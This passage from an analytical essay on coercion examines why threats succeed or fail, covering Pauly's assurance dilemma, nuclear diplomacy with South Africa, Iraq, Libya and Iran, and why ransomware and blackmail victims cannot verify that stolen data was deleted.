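One explanation is that strong states risk too little when they make threats. Cebul and colleagues cite Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016), a book about American attempts to coerce weak states, for this view. A country that can bomb another at almost no risk might do so over something it hardly cares about. The target learns that it may be bombed, but not that the coercer would fight a long war if bombing failed. A target that thinks it can survive the bombing may decide to wait it out.

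The figures on shows of force fit this explanation. Threats worked half the time when the coercer mobilised or staged conspicuous manoeuvres, and only one time in eight when it didn't. But the states that made these shows of force may already have cared more about the dispute. The explanation also works best when the target could bear the threatened harm. It explains less well why Saddam refused in early 2003, when an invasion force was gathering on his border, although some scholars think he still doubted that the Americans would accept the casualties.

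Strong states may also fail because they ask for too much. A ruler who expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, by complying may have nothing worse to fear from refusing. But demands to change a leader or regime can't account for most of the failures, since only 23 of the 210 episodes involved one and 123 ended without full compliance. Some of the territorial demands may have been just as hard to accept, though.

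### Refusing in order to deter

A weak state might also fight a war it expects to lose because it is thinking about the next demand. In the model in *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), a target that gives in loses reputation as well as what it hands over, because it has shown that threats work on it.

Suppose a weak state would lose 60 by fighting a war and 40 by meeting a demand. It should concede, unless conceding would also invite later demands that bring a further reputational loss of 30. Its total loss from conceding would then be 70, so it should fight. If the coercer knows about the reputational loss, it can still avoid a war by asking for 10 less or giving the target 10 in compensation. If it thinks this loss is only 15, it will put the target's total loss at 55 and wrongly expect it to concede. Sechser argues that military strength makes coercers more likely to underestimate reputational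 losses and offer too little. In later work, which Cebul and colleagues summarise, he found that targets resisted more often when the coercer was nearby, had attacked them before, or could project its power more easily, all of which make further demands more likely.

Sechser illustrates the model with Finland in 1939. That autumn the Soviet Union also threatened Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three accepted Soviet garrisons, and Moscow annexed them the following summer. Finland fought and lost, ceding about a tenth of its territory, but stayed independent. The model would predict this outcome if Finnish resistance persuaded Stalin that taking the rest would not be worth the losses. But Finland also had forests, a harsh winter and a better chance of foreign help, so the Baltic states might not have done as well by refusing.

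Fighting to deter future challengers uses up the means of fighting them. Suppose a state has the resources for one war and faces three potential challengers. If it fights the first, it may earn a reputation for toughness, but it will be too exhausted to fight the other two. Daniel Treisman argues in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) that when resources are limited, it can be rational to give in to some challengers and save the resources for others. Britain did something like this around 1900, when it was increasingly worried about Germany. It let the United States build and control a canal across Central America, and it accepted a settlement of the Alaska boundary that mostly favoured the Americans. These concessions did not lead the United States to demand Canada. Whether giving in is wise depends on who is watching, what they would do next, and what the state could still defend after a fight.

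Cebul and colleagues think many refusals have a simpler explanation. In Sechser's model, refusing is worthwhile because it discourages later demands. In theirs, the target expects to fight eventually whatever it does, and to lose 60 by fighting. Conceding now would only add a loss of 40, so it has reason to refuse even if it doesn't care about its reputation. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in practice, since a target that expects further demands has both reasons to refuse. In principle, though, secrecy should make a target readier to concede if it is concerned with its reputation, but not if it expects a war regardless.

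Cebul and colleagues expect this fear to grow with the coercer's strength, because a state that is likely to win a war is more willing to threaten one again. They cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's account of the Korean War. When American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao Zedong concluded that war with the United States was coming in any case, and he dismissed later American promises of restraint.

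### The assurance dilemma

Pauly's assurance dilemma goes a step further, from a coercer's strength to the steps it takes to make a particular threat more believable.

Max Abrahms had earlier described a similar problem in terrorism, which he called the credibility paradox. As Cebul and colleagues explain it, terrorists who escalate their violence show that they can carry out their threats, but they also convince governments that no concession will satisfy them. Abrahms attributes this to a mental shortcut: people infer extreme aims from extreme methods. Cebul and colleagues object that his account doesn't allow for a coercer that strengthens its threat without weakening its promise. The inference may also be more reasonable than it sounds, since a group willing to kill bystanders over a small demand has shown something about how it would pursue a larger one.

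The compliance rule depends on the gap between *t*, the chance of harm if the target refuses, and *r*, the chance of harm if it complies. Strength and escalation tend to raise both. If the harm would be a loss of 100 and the concession a loss of 50, the target should comply when the gap is more than 0.5. A military build-up that raises *t* from 0.5 to 0.8 and *r* from 0.2 to 0.25 widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.55, so the target should now give in. But *t* can't rise above 1, so a coercer whose threats everyone already believes has little to gain from making them more believable. If the same build-up raises *t* only from 0.95 to 0.98 but *r* from 0.3 to 0.5, the gap shrinks from 0.65 to 0.48, and a target that would have complied should refuse.

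Even an honest coercer can face this dilemma, although some coercers want to punish the target even if it complies. In 1975 Cambodia seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew's release, because he wanted to set an example for others. Pauly is more interested in coercers that would like to stop but can't, or that may change their minds.

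A stronger state can fail to get compliance when it ties several demands to the same punishment. If a government faces one set of sanctions for both its weapons programme and its treatment of its own people, giving up only the weapons brings no relief. Pauly calls such demands entangled. Combining demands makes political sense because each new one can bring in supporters who help make the sanctions more severe, but those supporters then have to agree before anyone can lift the sanctions.

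Allies a coercer can't control, known as spoilers, can cause similar trouble. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York, and promised it a safe retreat. He had needed his Native American allies to make his threat effective, but he couldn't make them keep his promise. They had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder, which the terms denied them, and they attacked the retreating column, causing dozens of casualties.

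A government that hands over a secret weapon also proves that it had one, and the coercer may become angrier or start to wonder what else it is hiding. A guilty target may therefore be safer saying nothing, even if it would prefer to give the weapon up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studies Iraq's weapons programmes, calls a version of this problem the cheater's dilemma. Pauly proposes a remedy for each of these problems, but all of them require the coercer to do something besides increasing the pressure.

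### An experiment with the American public

Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in March 2018 with a nationally representative online survey of 1,028 Americans. Participants played policy advisers in an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the Americans refused. Fictional experts explained that China would harass American forces in the East China Sea to push them out of the region.

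The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some participants read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others read that the United States was. All participants also read about an earlier dispute between China and Vietnam, which had ended in 2020 with an agreement to divide the Paracel Islands. In one version China had kept to the agreement for five years, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

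Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused its demand, and how likely if the United States agreed. They also chose a response on a four-point scale of willingness to resist, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The estimates below compare the average answers in each pair of versions.

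| Answer | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of China's past restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that China would carry out its threat | +0.397 | −0.005 |
| Belief that China would hold back after compliance | −0.181 | +0.340 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.184 | −0.287 |

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, as the theory predicts. A record of restraint made the promise more believable and had no detectable effect on how believable the threat was. This suggests that a coercer can reassure a target without looking weak. In the full analysis, participants who read that China had kept its agreement with Vietnam were about 13 percent less willing to resist.

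But Chinese superiority also made participants less willing to resist. A separate statistical analysis found signs that the loss of trust pushed them towards refusing, but the stronger threat outweighed this effect, so greater power increased compliance overall. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power damages assurances, but it doesn't show that power is self-defeating. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical participant thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more credible. They suspect that extra power could reduce compliance when a threat is already highly credible, as in the second example above, but they didn't test this.

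A survey of the public is limited evidence about governments, because officials tend to be more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. The researchers argue that this makes the public a harder test, since ordinary people should be more likely to focus on the immediate threat and forget the promise. They also got similar results from the participants who most resembled policymakers. This gives some reason to think that the effects would point in the same direction among officials, but not that they would be the same size. The effects were modest even in the survey, where neither fact alone explained as much as 4 percent of the variation in any answer.

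The scenario also doesn't closely match the puzzle of weak states that defy strong ones. The target was the United States, which could lose its advantage in one region without being at anyone's mercy. The islands weren't American, so giving them up may have seemed a minor loss or, to people who worried about Japan, dishonourable. The statistical analysis that separates the effect of the threat from that of the promise assumes that nothing else influenced both the participants' beliefs and their choices, which nobody can verify. The survey's main strength is its random assignment, which shows that changing only a coercer's record can change people's willingness to give in.

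### South Africa and Iraq

Pauly studied the records of four governments that came under pressure over their nuclear programmes to find out what threatened governments think. He counts 21 attempts to stop such programmes by threatening sanctions or force, of which 15 (71 percent) produced a concession. This success rate isn't comparable with the one for stronger coercers in Sechser's data, which is about half as high. Pauly counts any nuclear concession, including partial and temporary ones, and he includes South Africa's disarmament after 1989, which he attributes mainly to other causes. His evidence for his theory is what the targets said and when they gave way, rather than the success rate.

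From 1975, the United States and others pressed South Africa's white-minority government to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In the summer of 1977, Soviet satellites spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The American ambassador warned of the "most serious consequences," and France threatened to cut off fuel for a power station. South Africa called off its planned test but later built bombs in secret.

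South Africa's diplomats in Washington believed the threats. They reported that UN sanctions were noticeably closer, but also that American policy against white rule had its own momentum and would be hard to slow. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, recalled the choice this way: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

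South Africa was also under pressure over apartheid, and those demands became harder to separate from the nuclear ones. President Ronald Reagan tried to deal with the nuclear question on its own in the early 1980s, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto to pass a sanctions law that combined the two issues. That year an American envoy told South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform at home. Relief became possible only after a new president, F. W. de Klerk, decided in 1989 to give way on both issues. The United States lifted the sanctions on July 10, 1991, the day South Africa completed its accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

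These records show that South African officials expected punishment whatever they did about the bomb. They might have kept it even if they had expected relief. They feared the Soviet Union and the Cuban troops in Angola, and in 1981 Botha told Reagan that he didn't want to sign the treaty because speculation about a South African bomb was a useful deterrent. Reagan's attempt to separate the issues might have tested this, but he relaxed the nuclear demand at the same time, so South Africa never had to choose. There was also a reason to combine the demands. Many Americans cared more about ending apartheid than about the treaty, and a believable promise to lift the sanctions in return for a signature would have meant giving up pressure on apartheid.

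De Klerk's government still worried about confessing. It dismantled its six bombs in secret and planned to admit only that it had made weapons-grade uranium. Officials had watched UN inspectors destroy Iraqi equipment after the 1991 Gulf War and feared the same treatment. De Klerk didn't disclose the bombs until March 1993, long after they had been dismantled.

UN sanctions on Iraq were to remain until inspectors confirmed that it had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and no long-range missiles. Saddam ordered the destruction of his stocks in 1991 but kept secret much of what had existed, and his officials destroyed records that could have proved what they had done. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil told a scientist drafting Iraq's nuclear declaration to mention only activities that outsiders already knew about. When inspectors produced new evidence, Iraq admitted a little more.

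The best test of this pattern came in August 1995, when Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence officers. Within a week, Iraqi security officials had drawn up a report on which weapons programmes he knew about and which of them Iraq had declared. Once Kamil had talked, Iraq had less to lose by confessing. The regime then released what it had been hiding and left boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm for the inspectors to find.

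Iraq's confession made things worse, although a CIA review in 2004 concluded that it had been a genuine attempt to come clean. It revealed biological weapons work more extensive than anyone had suspected, which convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things and was probably still hiding some. By then Iraq had no secret arsenal left to give up. The inspectors asked for access to more sites, including Saddam's palaces, and the Iraqis took this as proof that the inspections were a cover for overthrowing him.

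Saddam's private meetings make this unusually good evidence, but they don't show that a better promise would have been enough. Iraq had made its compliance almost impossible to prove, so its coercers had reason to be suspicious. American officials also soon stopped promising much in return for compliance. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said she disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq disarmed. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Pauly accepts that from then on the size of the demand was an obstacle too. When a ruler's enemies want him gone, an impossible demand and a worthless promise give him much the same reason to refuse.

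### Libya and Iran

Libya is a harder case for Pauly, because its deal of December 2003 came only nine months after the invasion of Iraq, and many people have concluded that Qaddafi was frightened into it. Pauly argues that the invasion, and later the capture of Saddam, deepened Qaddafi's suspicions and led him to demand assurances rather than simply give in. American and British negotiators spent months providing them. They kept potential spoilers out of the talks and privately showed the Libyans intelligence on the smuggling network that had supplied Libya's weapons programme, so the Libyans could see that a confession would reveal little the two governments didn't already know.

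The two explanations are compatible. A frightened ruler has more reason to want a deal and to ask whether the other side will honour it. The evidence on Qaddafi's thinking is thinner than the evidence on Saddam's. Nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's archives after the 2011 civil war, so much of the story comes from British and American participants, who might credit their own diplomacy.

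Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, even though the intervention against Qaddafi four years earlier should have made American promises harder to believe. Targets evidently don't treat one broken promise as proof that the next will be worthless. They may consider the terms on offer and how badly they need relief, as well as the coercer's record.

Iran had already made a smaller concession in 2003, when it scaled back its effort to design a nuclear weapon after the invasion of Iraq. Washington had promised nothing and made no attempt to reassure it. Asked what Iran should learn from the war, a senior official in the Bush administration said, "Take a number." On a simple reading of the theory, Iran had no reason to concede. Pauly replies that the retreat was only partial, that Iran moved to work it could more easily deny, and that its leaders then began looking for assurances.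 He also allows that a target may need less assurance when the threat is more severe.

This fits the compliance rule, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any concession made without an assurance could be explained as a gamble by the target. The rule also suggests a more specific explanation. Iran could suspend part of its programme and keep most of what it had learned, so *C* was small, and even a slightly better chance of avoiding an invasion could justify the suspension. If that is right, threats without assurances should tend to produce small, reversible concessions, and should seldom make a target give up something it can't replace.

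The 2015 agreement required more of Iran and gave it more in return. The Obama administration negotiated only over the nuclear programme, leaving out Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and separated the nuclear sanctions from the others so that it could lift them. Pauly adds that Iran entered negotiations only after the most credible period of Israeli threats had passed, which is difficult to explain if threats alone made it negotiate. But better assurances were only part of what had changed, because Iran also gained a good deal from the agreement and both countries had elected presidents who wanted one.

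President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the following year. In a much smaller bargain in 2023, Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue, which went to an account in Qatar. Before Iran could use any of the money, Hamas, the Palestinian group that it supports, attacked Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the account again over this separate dispute, although Iran had done what the bargain required.

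The United States and Iran opened new nuclear talks in April 2025. On June 13, two days before the next round was due, Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its military commanders. American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on June 22. In September the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted came back into force, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the agreement.

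Iran had not accepted the American demand to stop enriching uranium, so these attacks didn't punish it for complying, and someone who believes in coercion could say they merely carried out a threat. But they show why Pauly was right to treat Israel as a potential spoiler, because Israel attacked while the United States was still negotiating. Even after more bombing, any Iranian government considering another agreement would still have to ask whether an American president could restrain Israel and bind the next president, and whether it would lose the promised relief over a dispute about another issue.

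## Threats that survive payment: copies and hidden weapons

A government that gives in to sanctions or a threat of bombing can check whether the banks have released its money and whether the aircraft carriers have left. But a blackmail victim who has paid can't check whether the photograph still exists. Even a blackmailer who has burned it has no good way to show that there are no other prints.

### What compliance does to the means of harm

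A kidnapper who releases a hostage no longer has the means to carry out the threat. The kidnapper could seize somebody else later, but would have to start over against a family that now takes precautions. Other coercers can do exactly what they promised and remain just as able to carry out the threat.

| Means of harm | What the coercer can do after the target complies | What the target can check |
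|---|---|---|
| Hostage | Release the hostage | Whether the hostage has come home |
| Encrypted files | Hand over the key | Whether the files open |
| Declared weapon | Destroy it before witnesses | Whether that weapon is gone |
| Secret or stolen file | Hand over or delete a copy | Nothing about other copies |
| Concealed stockpile | Destroy what it chooses to show | Nothing about what it hasn't shown |

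A file is hard to surrender because copying it takes almost no effort and leaves the original intact. Destroying nine-tenths of a stockpile of artillery shells reduces the harm the coercer can do, but deleting nine of ten copies of a file does not. If the stockpile is concealed, though, the target doesn't know whether it has seen nine-tenths of the shells or one-tenth. An auditor who knows that a warehouse held a hundred crates can stop after counting a hundred. Without that figure, the auditor can't know when to stop, because even if the warehouse is now empty, there may be more crates elsewhere.

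The same problem can extend to declared weapons. A government that destroys every missile on its list may still have missiles it left off, so the witnesses' report shows that no missiles remain only if the list was complete.

### Showing the weapon or hiding it

Hiding a weapon prevents the target from destroying it in advance, but also from confirming its removal after complying. If the coercer revealed the weapon, the target would know that the threat was real and could later watch the weapon being dismantled, but it would also know where the weapon was and could attack it first.

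Suppose the target would lose 100 from the threatened harm and 50 from the concession. Under the compliance rule, the target should give in only if the harm is more than 50 percentage points likelier after refusal than after compliance. If the coercer reveals its weapon, suppose the target has a 60 percent chance of destroying it before it can be used. The chance of harm is then at most 40 percent after refusal. It might be only 5 percent after compliance, because the target can watch the weapon's removal, so the gap is at most 35 points. If the coercer hides the weapon, the target may be 80 percent sure that it exists, and so expect an 80 percent chance of harm after refusal. It may also see a 50 percent chance that the coercer will use the weapon even after the target complies, which leaves a gap of 30 points. The target should refuse in both cases, even if the weapon is real and the coercer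 would willingly give it up.

A weapon that can survive discovery avoids this problem. In the example, revealing the weapon works if the target's chance of destroying it is below 45 percent. Missile submarines come close to being such a weapon, because their owners can reveal how many they have while hiding where they are. Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow counted the launchers on submarines whose patrol routes stayed secret, which was possible because each side could photograph the other's shipyards and ports from space. If someone builds a weapon unobserved, others can't confirm how many they have.

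The coercer could also use a little of the weapon to prove that it has some. This makes the threat more believable without revealing a location, but the target still doesn't know how much remains. If people have died, the target also has new reasons to doubt the coercer's restraint. Alternatively, the coercer could open its stores only after the target has complied. It then has less reason to fear an attack, but the target still can't be sure that it has opened all of them.

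### What one destroyed stockpile proves

Suppose the coercer leads witnesses to a stockpile and destroys it. If the target had thought there was a 40 percent chance that a second stockpile existed elsewhere, that estimate need not fall.

Whether it does depends on how likely the coercer was to make this gesture with and without a second stockpile. Let *a* be the chance that a coercer with only one stockpile would destroy it, and *b* the chance that a coercer with another in reserve would destroy the first. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, puts the target's new belief in a second stockpile at

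0.4*b* / (0.4*b* + 0.6*a*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the target's suspicion that there is a second stockpile stays at 40 percent, because the coercer was equally likely to destroy the first one either way. But a coercer gives up less by destroying a stockpile if it has another, so *b* may be higher than *a*. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.9, the target's suspicion rises to about 55 percent. Iraq's 1995 confession increased suspicion for a related reason, since it showed how much Iraq had been able to hide.

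The gesture can also reassure the target. A coercer with more to conceal may not want inspectors in the country, so *b* could be smaller than *a*. Swapping the two numbers lowers the target's suspicion to 27 percent. The first stockpile is also no longer a threat, whatever the target concludes about a second.

A search gives better evidence than a gesture. Let *f* be the chance that inspectors would find a second stockpile if there were one. If they look and find nothing, the target's belief falls from 40 percent to 0.4(1 − *f*) / (1 − 0.4*f*):

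| Chance that the search would find it (*f*) | Belief after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% |
| 0.9 | 6.3% |

Searching again helps only if inspectors reach new places. Suppose they can never get into 30 percent of the places where the coercer might have hidden a second stockpile. However often they search the rest, the target's estimate of the chance that a second stockpile exists can't fall below about 17 percent. That may be low enough, since the target in the first section's example, where harm followed refusal nine times in ten, could tolerate a risk of betrayal of up to 40 percent. But the target also has to estimate the share of hiding places that inspectors can't reach, which is hard to do without knowing what they are looking for.

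### The blackmailer who returns

The word "blackmail" once meant something close to Danegeld. Scottish raiders took money, corn or cattle from people in the north of England in return for protection. According to Ginsburg and Shechtman's *Blackmail*, an English statute of 1601 made it a felony punishable by death both to receive and to make such payments. Later laws extended the offence to threatening letters and then to threats of exposure.

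Ginsburg and Shechtman wrote a paper in 1979 to explain why it should be a crime to demand money for not doing something legal. In their example, a man photographs a temperance advocate drinking whiskey and offers to sell the advocate the negative, though he could legally have sent the picture to a newspaper. They argue that blackmail wastes effort. If somebody spends $200 digging up a secret and then collects $300 for keeping it quiet, society has used up $200 and the secret is still hidden, as it was before.

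The example works only if the secret stays hidden after the advocate pays. Handing over a negative was about as close as anyone could come to handing over a secret, since all later prints came from it, but the buyer couldn't know how many prints the seller had already made. If the seller can use one of them to demand more money, the advocate has paid $300 for temporary silence, and digging up secrets is more profitable than the $300 suggests.

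Ginsburg and Shechtman also point out that a blackmailer gains nothing from the victim by publishing. Publication can't be undone, so its only value, apart from spite, is to show future victims that the blackmailer carries out threats. A blackmailer with no plans to target anyone else therefore has little reason to publish, but can still demand more from the same victim.

*Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki, 2025) starts from this problem. The blackmailer can't commit to staying away after being paid, but the victim may still pay. The payment includes what Leppämäki calls a blackmail premium, which compensates the blackmailer for not taking the money and revealing the information anyway. As with the stream of payments that Shavell and Spier describe, the victim pays for silence while the blackmailer still has the secret.

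Lawyers have argued over whether courts should make the blackmailer's promise stronger or weaker. The legal scholar Joseph Isenbergh proposed making agreements to keep quiet unenforceable, which would presumably lower what anyone would pay for them. Block and McGee, in *Blackmail from A to Z*, object that his scheme tailors the law to economic goals and follows no principle of justice. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, leans toward making the promise stronger. It blames the black market for leaving victims exposed to blackmailers who publish anyway or keep returning, and imagines well-known firms doing the business openly. A contract might restrain a firm that came back for more money under its own name. It would do much less about an employee who kept a copy and leaked it anonymously, because the victim would have to prove the source of the leak.

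### Keys and deletions

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can charge for the key. Many gangs now copy the files first and also threaten to publish them. A victim who pays may be buying the key, a promise to delete the stolen copy, or both.

A victim can test a decryption key by running it and seeing whether the files open. This doesn't make the seller honest, but victims who are cheated find out quickly and can warn others. WannaCry's victims suspected within days that they had been cheated. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly puts the attackers' takings after a week at only $95,000. When criminals attacked Baltimore's city government in 2019 and demanded $76,000, the mayor refused, partly because nothing guaranteed that the files would be unlocked.

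A victim can't test a promise to delete stolen data the way it can test a promise to supply a decryption key. If the attackers keep a copy and do nothing with it, the victim sees the same thing as if they had deleted everything. LockBit, a ransomware gang that supplied software to other criminals, known as affiliates, treated the two promises as equally safe. In extortion notes quoted in Krebs on Security's *BlackCat Ransomware Group Implodes After Apparent $22M Payment by Change Healthcare* (2024), it typically argued that if it failed to supply a key or to delete the data, "then nobody will pay us in the future." That argument is reasonable for keys, but it fails for deletion unless somebody can look inside the gang's computers.

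In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took control of LockBit's systems, which they had already infiltrated. The Record reported at the time that they found data there belonging to victims who had paid. In May, the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* stated that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes an analysis the agency released that October, in which LockBit's administration panel recorded no victim's data as deleted since 2022.

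The agency wanted to ruin the reputation of LockBit's leader, so it had a motive to publicise the worst of what it found. A panel with no record of deletions is also weaker evidence than the files themselves. But the investigators had the servers and didn't have to rely on what criminals or victims told them, so this is the best evidence available on whether a gang kept its word. It doesn't show how often LockBit used the retained data to demand a second payment.

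LockBit also broke promises about decryption keys. The National Crime Agency found numerous victims who had paid for a decryption tool that didn't work and got no help. But the gang could be scrupulous in public. In December 2022, after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital, LockBit apologised publicly, gave the hospital its key for free, and announced that it had expelled the affiliate for breaking its rules. The hospital could check whether the key worked, but nobody outside the gang could check whether the expulsion had happened. In fact, the affiliate was not expelled and went on to build 127 more attacks and negotiate with 50 victims.

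Affiliates did much of LockBit's negotiating, and according to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024), even they didn't know that the gang was keeping the data. An affiliate could therefore promise deletion in good faith, and even a victim skilled at spotting liars couldn't have told from talking to that affiliate that the promise was false.

Victims kept paying LockBit even though its promise to delete stolen data was doubtful. The US Justice Department's *US and UK disrupt LockBit ransomware variant* reports that the group received more than $120 million. Many victims presumably wanted the decryption key and treated deletion as an extra. Others may have doubted the promise but paid anyway, as a hospital might to keep patients' records from appearing online that week.

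### Two payments that didn't end the matter

Change Healthcare, an American company that handles medical claims and payments, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment* reports that Andrew Witty, the chief executive of its parent company, told Congress he had personally decided to pay. The money went to a gang called ALPHV or BlackCat. An affiliate of the gang then announced that it had carried out the theft, that the gang had disappeared without paying the affiliate's share, and that the data of millions of patients was "still with us" (BenefitsPRO, 2024). A second group, RansomHub, said it was working with this affiliate, posted screenshots of the data and tried to extort the company again.

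Paying one kidnapper usually frees the hostage even if the kidnappers quarrel over the money, because there is only one hostage. But each member of a hacking group can have a complete copy of a file. If five people have had access, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of keeping a copy, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one did. The person who takes the payment may be sincere and still not know whether someone else kept a copy.

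PowerSchool sells software that schools use to manage student records. On December 28, 2024, it discovered that an intruder had copied records from school systems across North America, and it received a ransom demand. American court documents put the demand at 30 bitcoins, then worth about $2.85 million. The intruder had not encrypted anything and the schools' systems kept running, so PowerSchool did not need a decryption key. It paid only to have the copied records deleted and prevent a leak. Dissent (2025), in *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*, writes that the company then told its clients it had observed the deletion and expected no further dissemination.

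On May 4, 2025, school boards including those in Toronto and neighbouring Peel received new demands over the same data. PowerSchool's explanation was that a member of the group had gone rogue, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025). The group had repeated its promise not to publish the data and had shown PowerSchool a video of it being erased with secure deletion software.

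The video has the same problem as the destroyed stockpile. A group could have made it whether it held one copy or several, so it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether other copies existed. The commissioner concluded that institutions should assume the thieves may still use stolen data unless there is clear evidence otherwise. By November 2025, there was no sign that anyone had published or sold the records. The payment may have helped prevent this, or the arrest of the nineteen-year-old student behind the attack, who received a four-year sentence that October, may have.

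Even a law-abiding company can struggle to prove that it has deleted data. Harder's *Ransom paid to hackers over Sask. school data is 'no guarantee'* reports that one Saskatchewan school division began ending its contract with PowerSchool in January 2022. The contract required the company to destroy the division's data and confirm it within five days. In March 2024 the division was still asking whether PowerSchool had purged the data, and it didn't get a direct answer. PowerSchool still had the data when the intruder took it later that year. A ransomware victim has no contract, no right to audit and no known company to sue, all of which the division had.

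It is much harder to say how often payers face a second demand. Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands* cites a 2024 study by Cybereason, a company that sells protection against ransomware, in which 78 percent of victims who paid suffered a second ransomware attack, often by the same attacker. That figure includes new break-ins, which may happen because the victim never fixed the original weakness, so it doesn't show how often a gang returns with data it had promised to delete. A reliable rate would require victims to admit that they had paid, and both PowerSchool and Change Healthcare's parent at first declined to say whether they had. Even that rate would miss copies that criminals have kept but not yet used.

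### Counting biological weapons

Disarmament inspectors face the problem of the hidden copy on a larger scale, and it is worse for weapons that are harder to count. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to count because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and usually come from large plants with operating records. After South Africa disclosed its six bombs in 1993, international inspectors compared its declared uranium with the records of the plant that produced it and found nothing to suggest that any was missing.

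Chemical weapons can be measured by weight, but verifying that a declared stockpile was destroyed does not rule out hidden or new weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013, and international inspectors correctly confirmed that everything on its list was destroyed. In April 2017, a nerve agent killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the international chemical weapons inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible. Syria had either kept some chemicals back or made more.

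There is no comparable total for biological weapons. Living organisms multiply, so the amount a government destroys is a poor guide to how much it could have later. Hospitals, vaccine makers and universities also work with dangerous organisms for legitimate reasons. An inspector who finds a laboratory doing this work has to judge what its staff intend, which is much harder than working out the purpose of a stored missile.

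The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans these weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly built up an enormous programme. Western governments had little idea of its scale until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years, and the visitors did not get into Russia's military laboratories.

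Other governments tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss a determined cheat and expose commercial and defence secrets. Supporters thought that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. Both points can be right. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of finding a hidden programme, a clean report lowers an estimated 40 percent chance that the programme exists only to 37.5 percent. But that risk of exposure might still deter a government tempted to cheat.

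A government may not know whether it has disarmed. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxins in 1970, and ordered American stocks destroyed. In 1975 a Senate committee investigated why the CIA still had a small quantity of toxin, which someone at the agency had kept despite the order. American officials who said in the early 1970s that the stocks were gone could have been wrong without knowing it.

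## What can make a promise to stop believable

A target that can't find out whether the coercer still has its weapon can instead consider whether the coercer would gain by using it again. If the coercer would gain *G* by breaking its promise, the target can rely on the promise as long as the coercer would lose more than *G* as a result. Future victims, a court, the coercer's own supporters or the target itself may be able to impose that loss, but only under certain conditions.

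### Reputation

A coercer that lives by threatening many people can lose more by cheating one of them than it gains. Suppose a kidnapping gang earns *π* from each ransom, and nobody will pay it again after learning that it cheated. Let *q* be the chance that future payers hear about a breach. The discount factor *d* now also allows for the chance that the gang's members will be dead or in prison before the next ransom. The gang will keep its word if

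*G* < *qdπ* / (1 − *d*).

If each ransom brings in 10, *d* is 0.9 and every breach becomes known, the gang's future ransoms are worth 90, and it won't risk them to extract another 30 from one family. It will cheat if there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone hears about it, because its expected loss falls to 22.5. It will also cheat if the police are closing in and *d* drops to 0.7, since its future ransoms are then worth only about 23. If one hostage could bring in an extra 100, cheating would pay even if every breach became known.

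About 98 percent of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely, even though kidnappers should find it especially hard to make a believable promise. In *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016), Anja Shortland, who studies the economics of crime at King's College London, points out that nobody can force a kidnapper to free a hostage once the ransom is paid, and that the hostage is a potential witness.

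Shortland gives much of the credit to a group of insurers at Lloyd's of London, where about 20 firms compete to sell this kind of cover. When someone kidnaps a customer, the insurer sends an experienced negotiator, who checks that the hostage is alive, advises on offers and manages the delivery of the money. The insurers can also tell one another in confidence how each case ended. By warning other payers, they can reduce a gang's future income much more than a bereaved family could, which raises *q* in the inequality.

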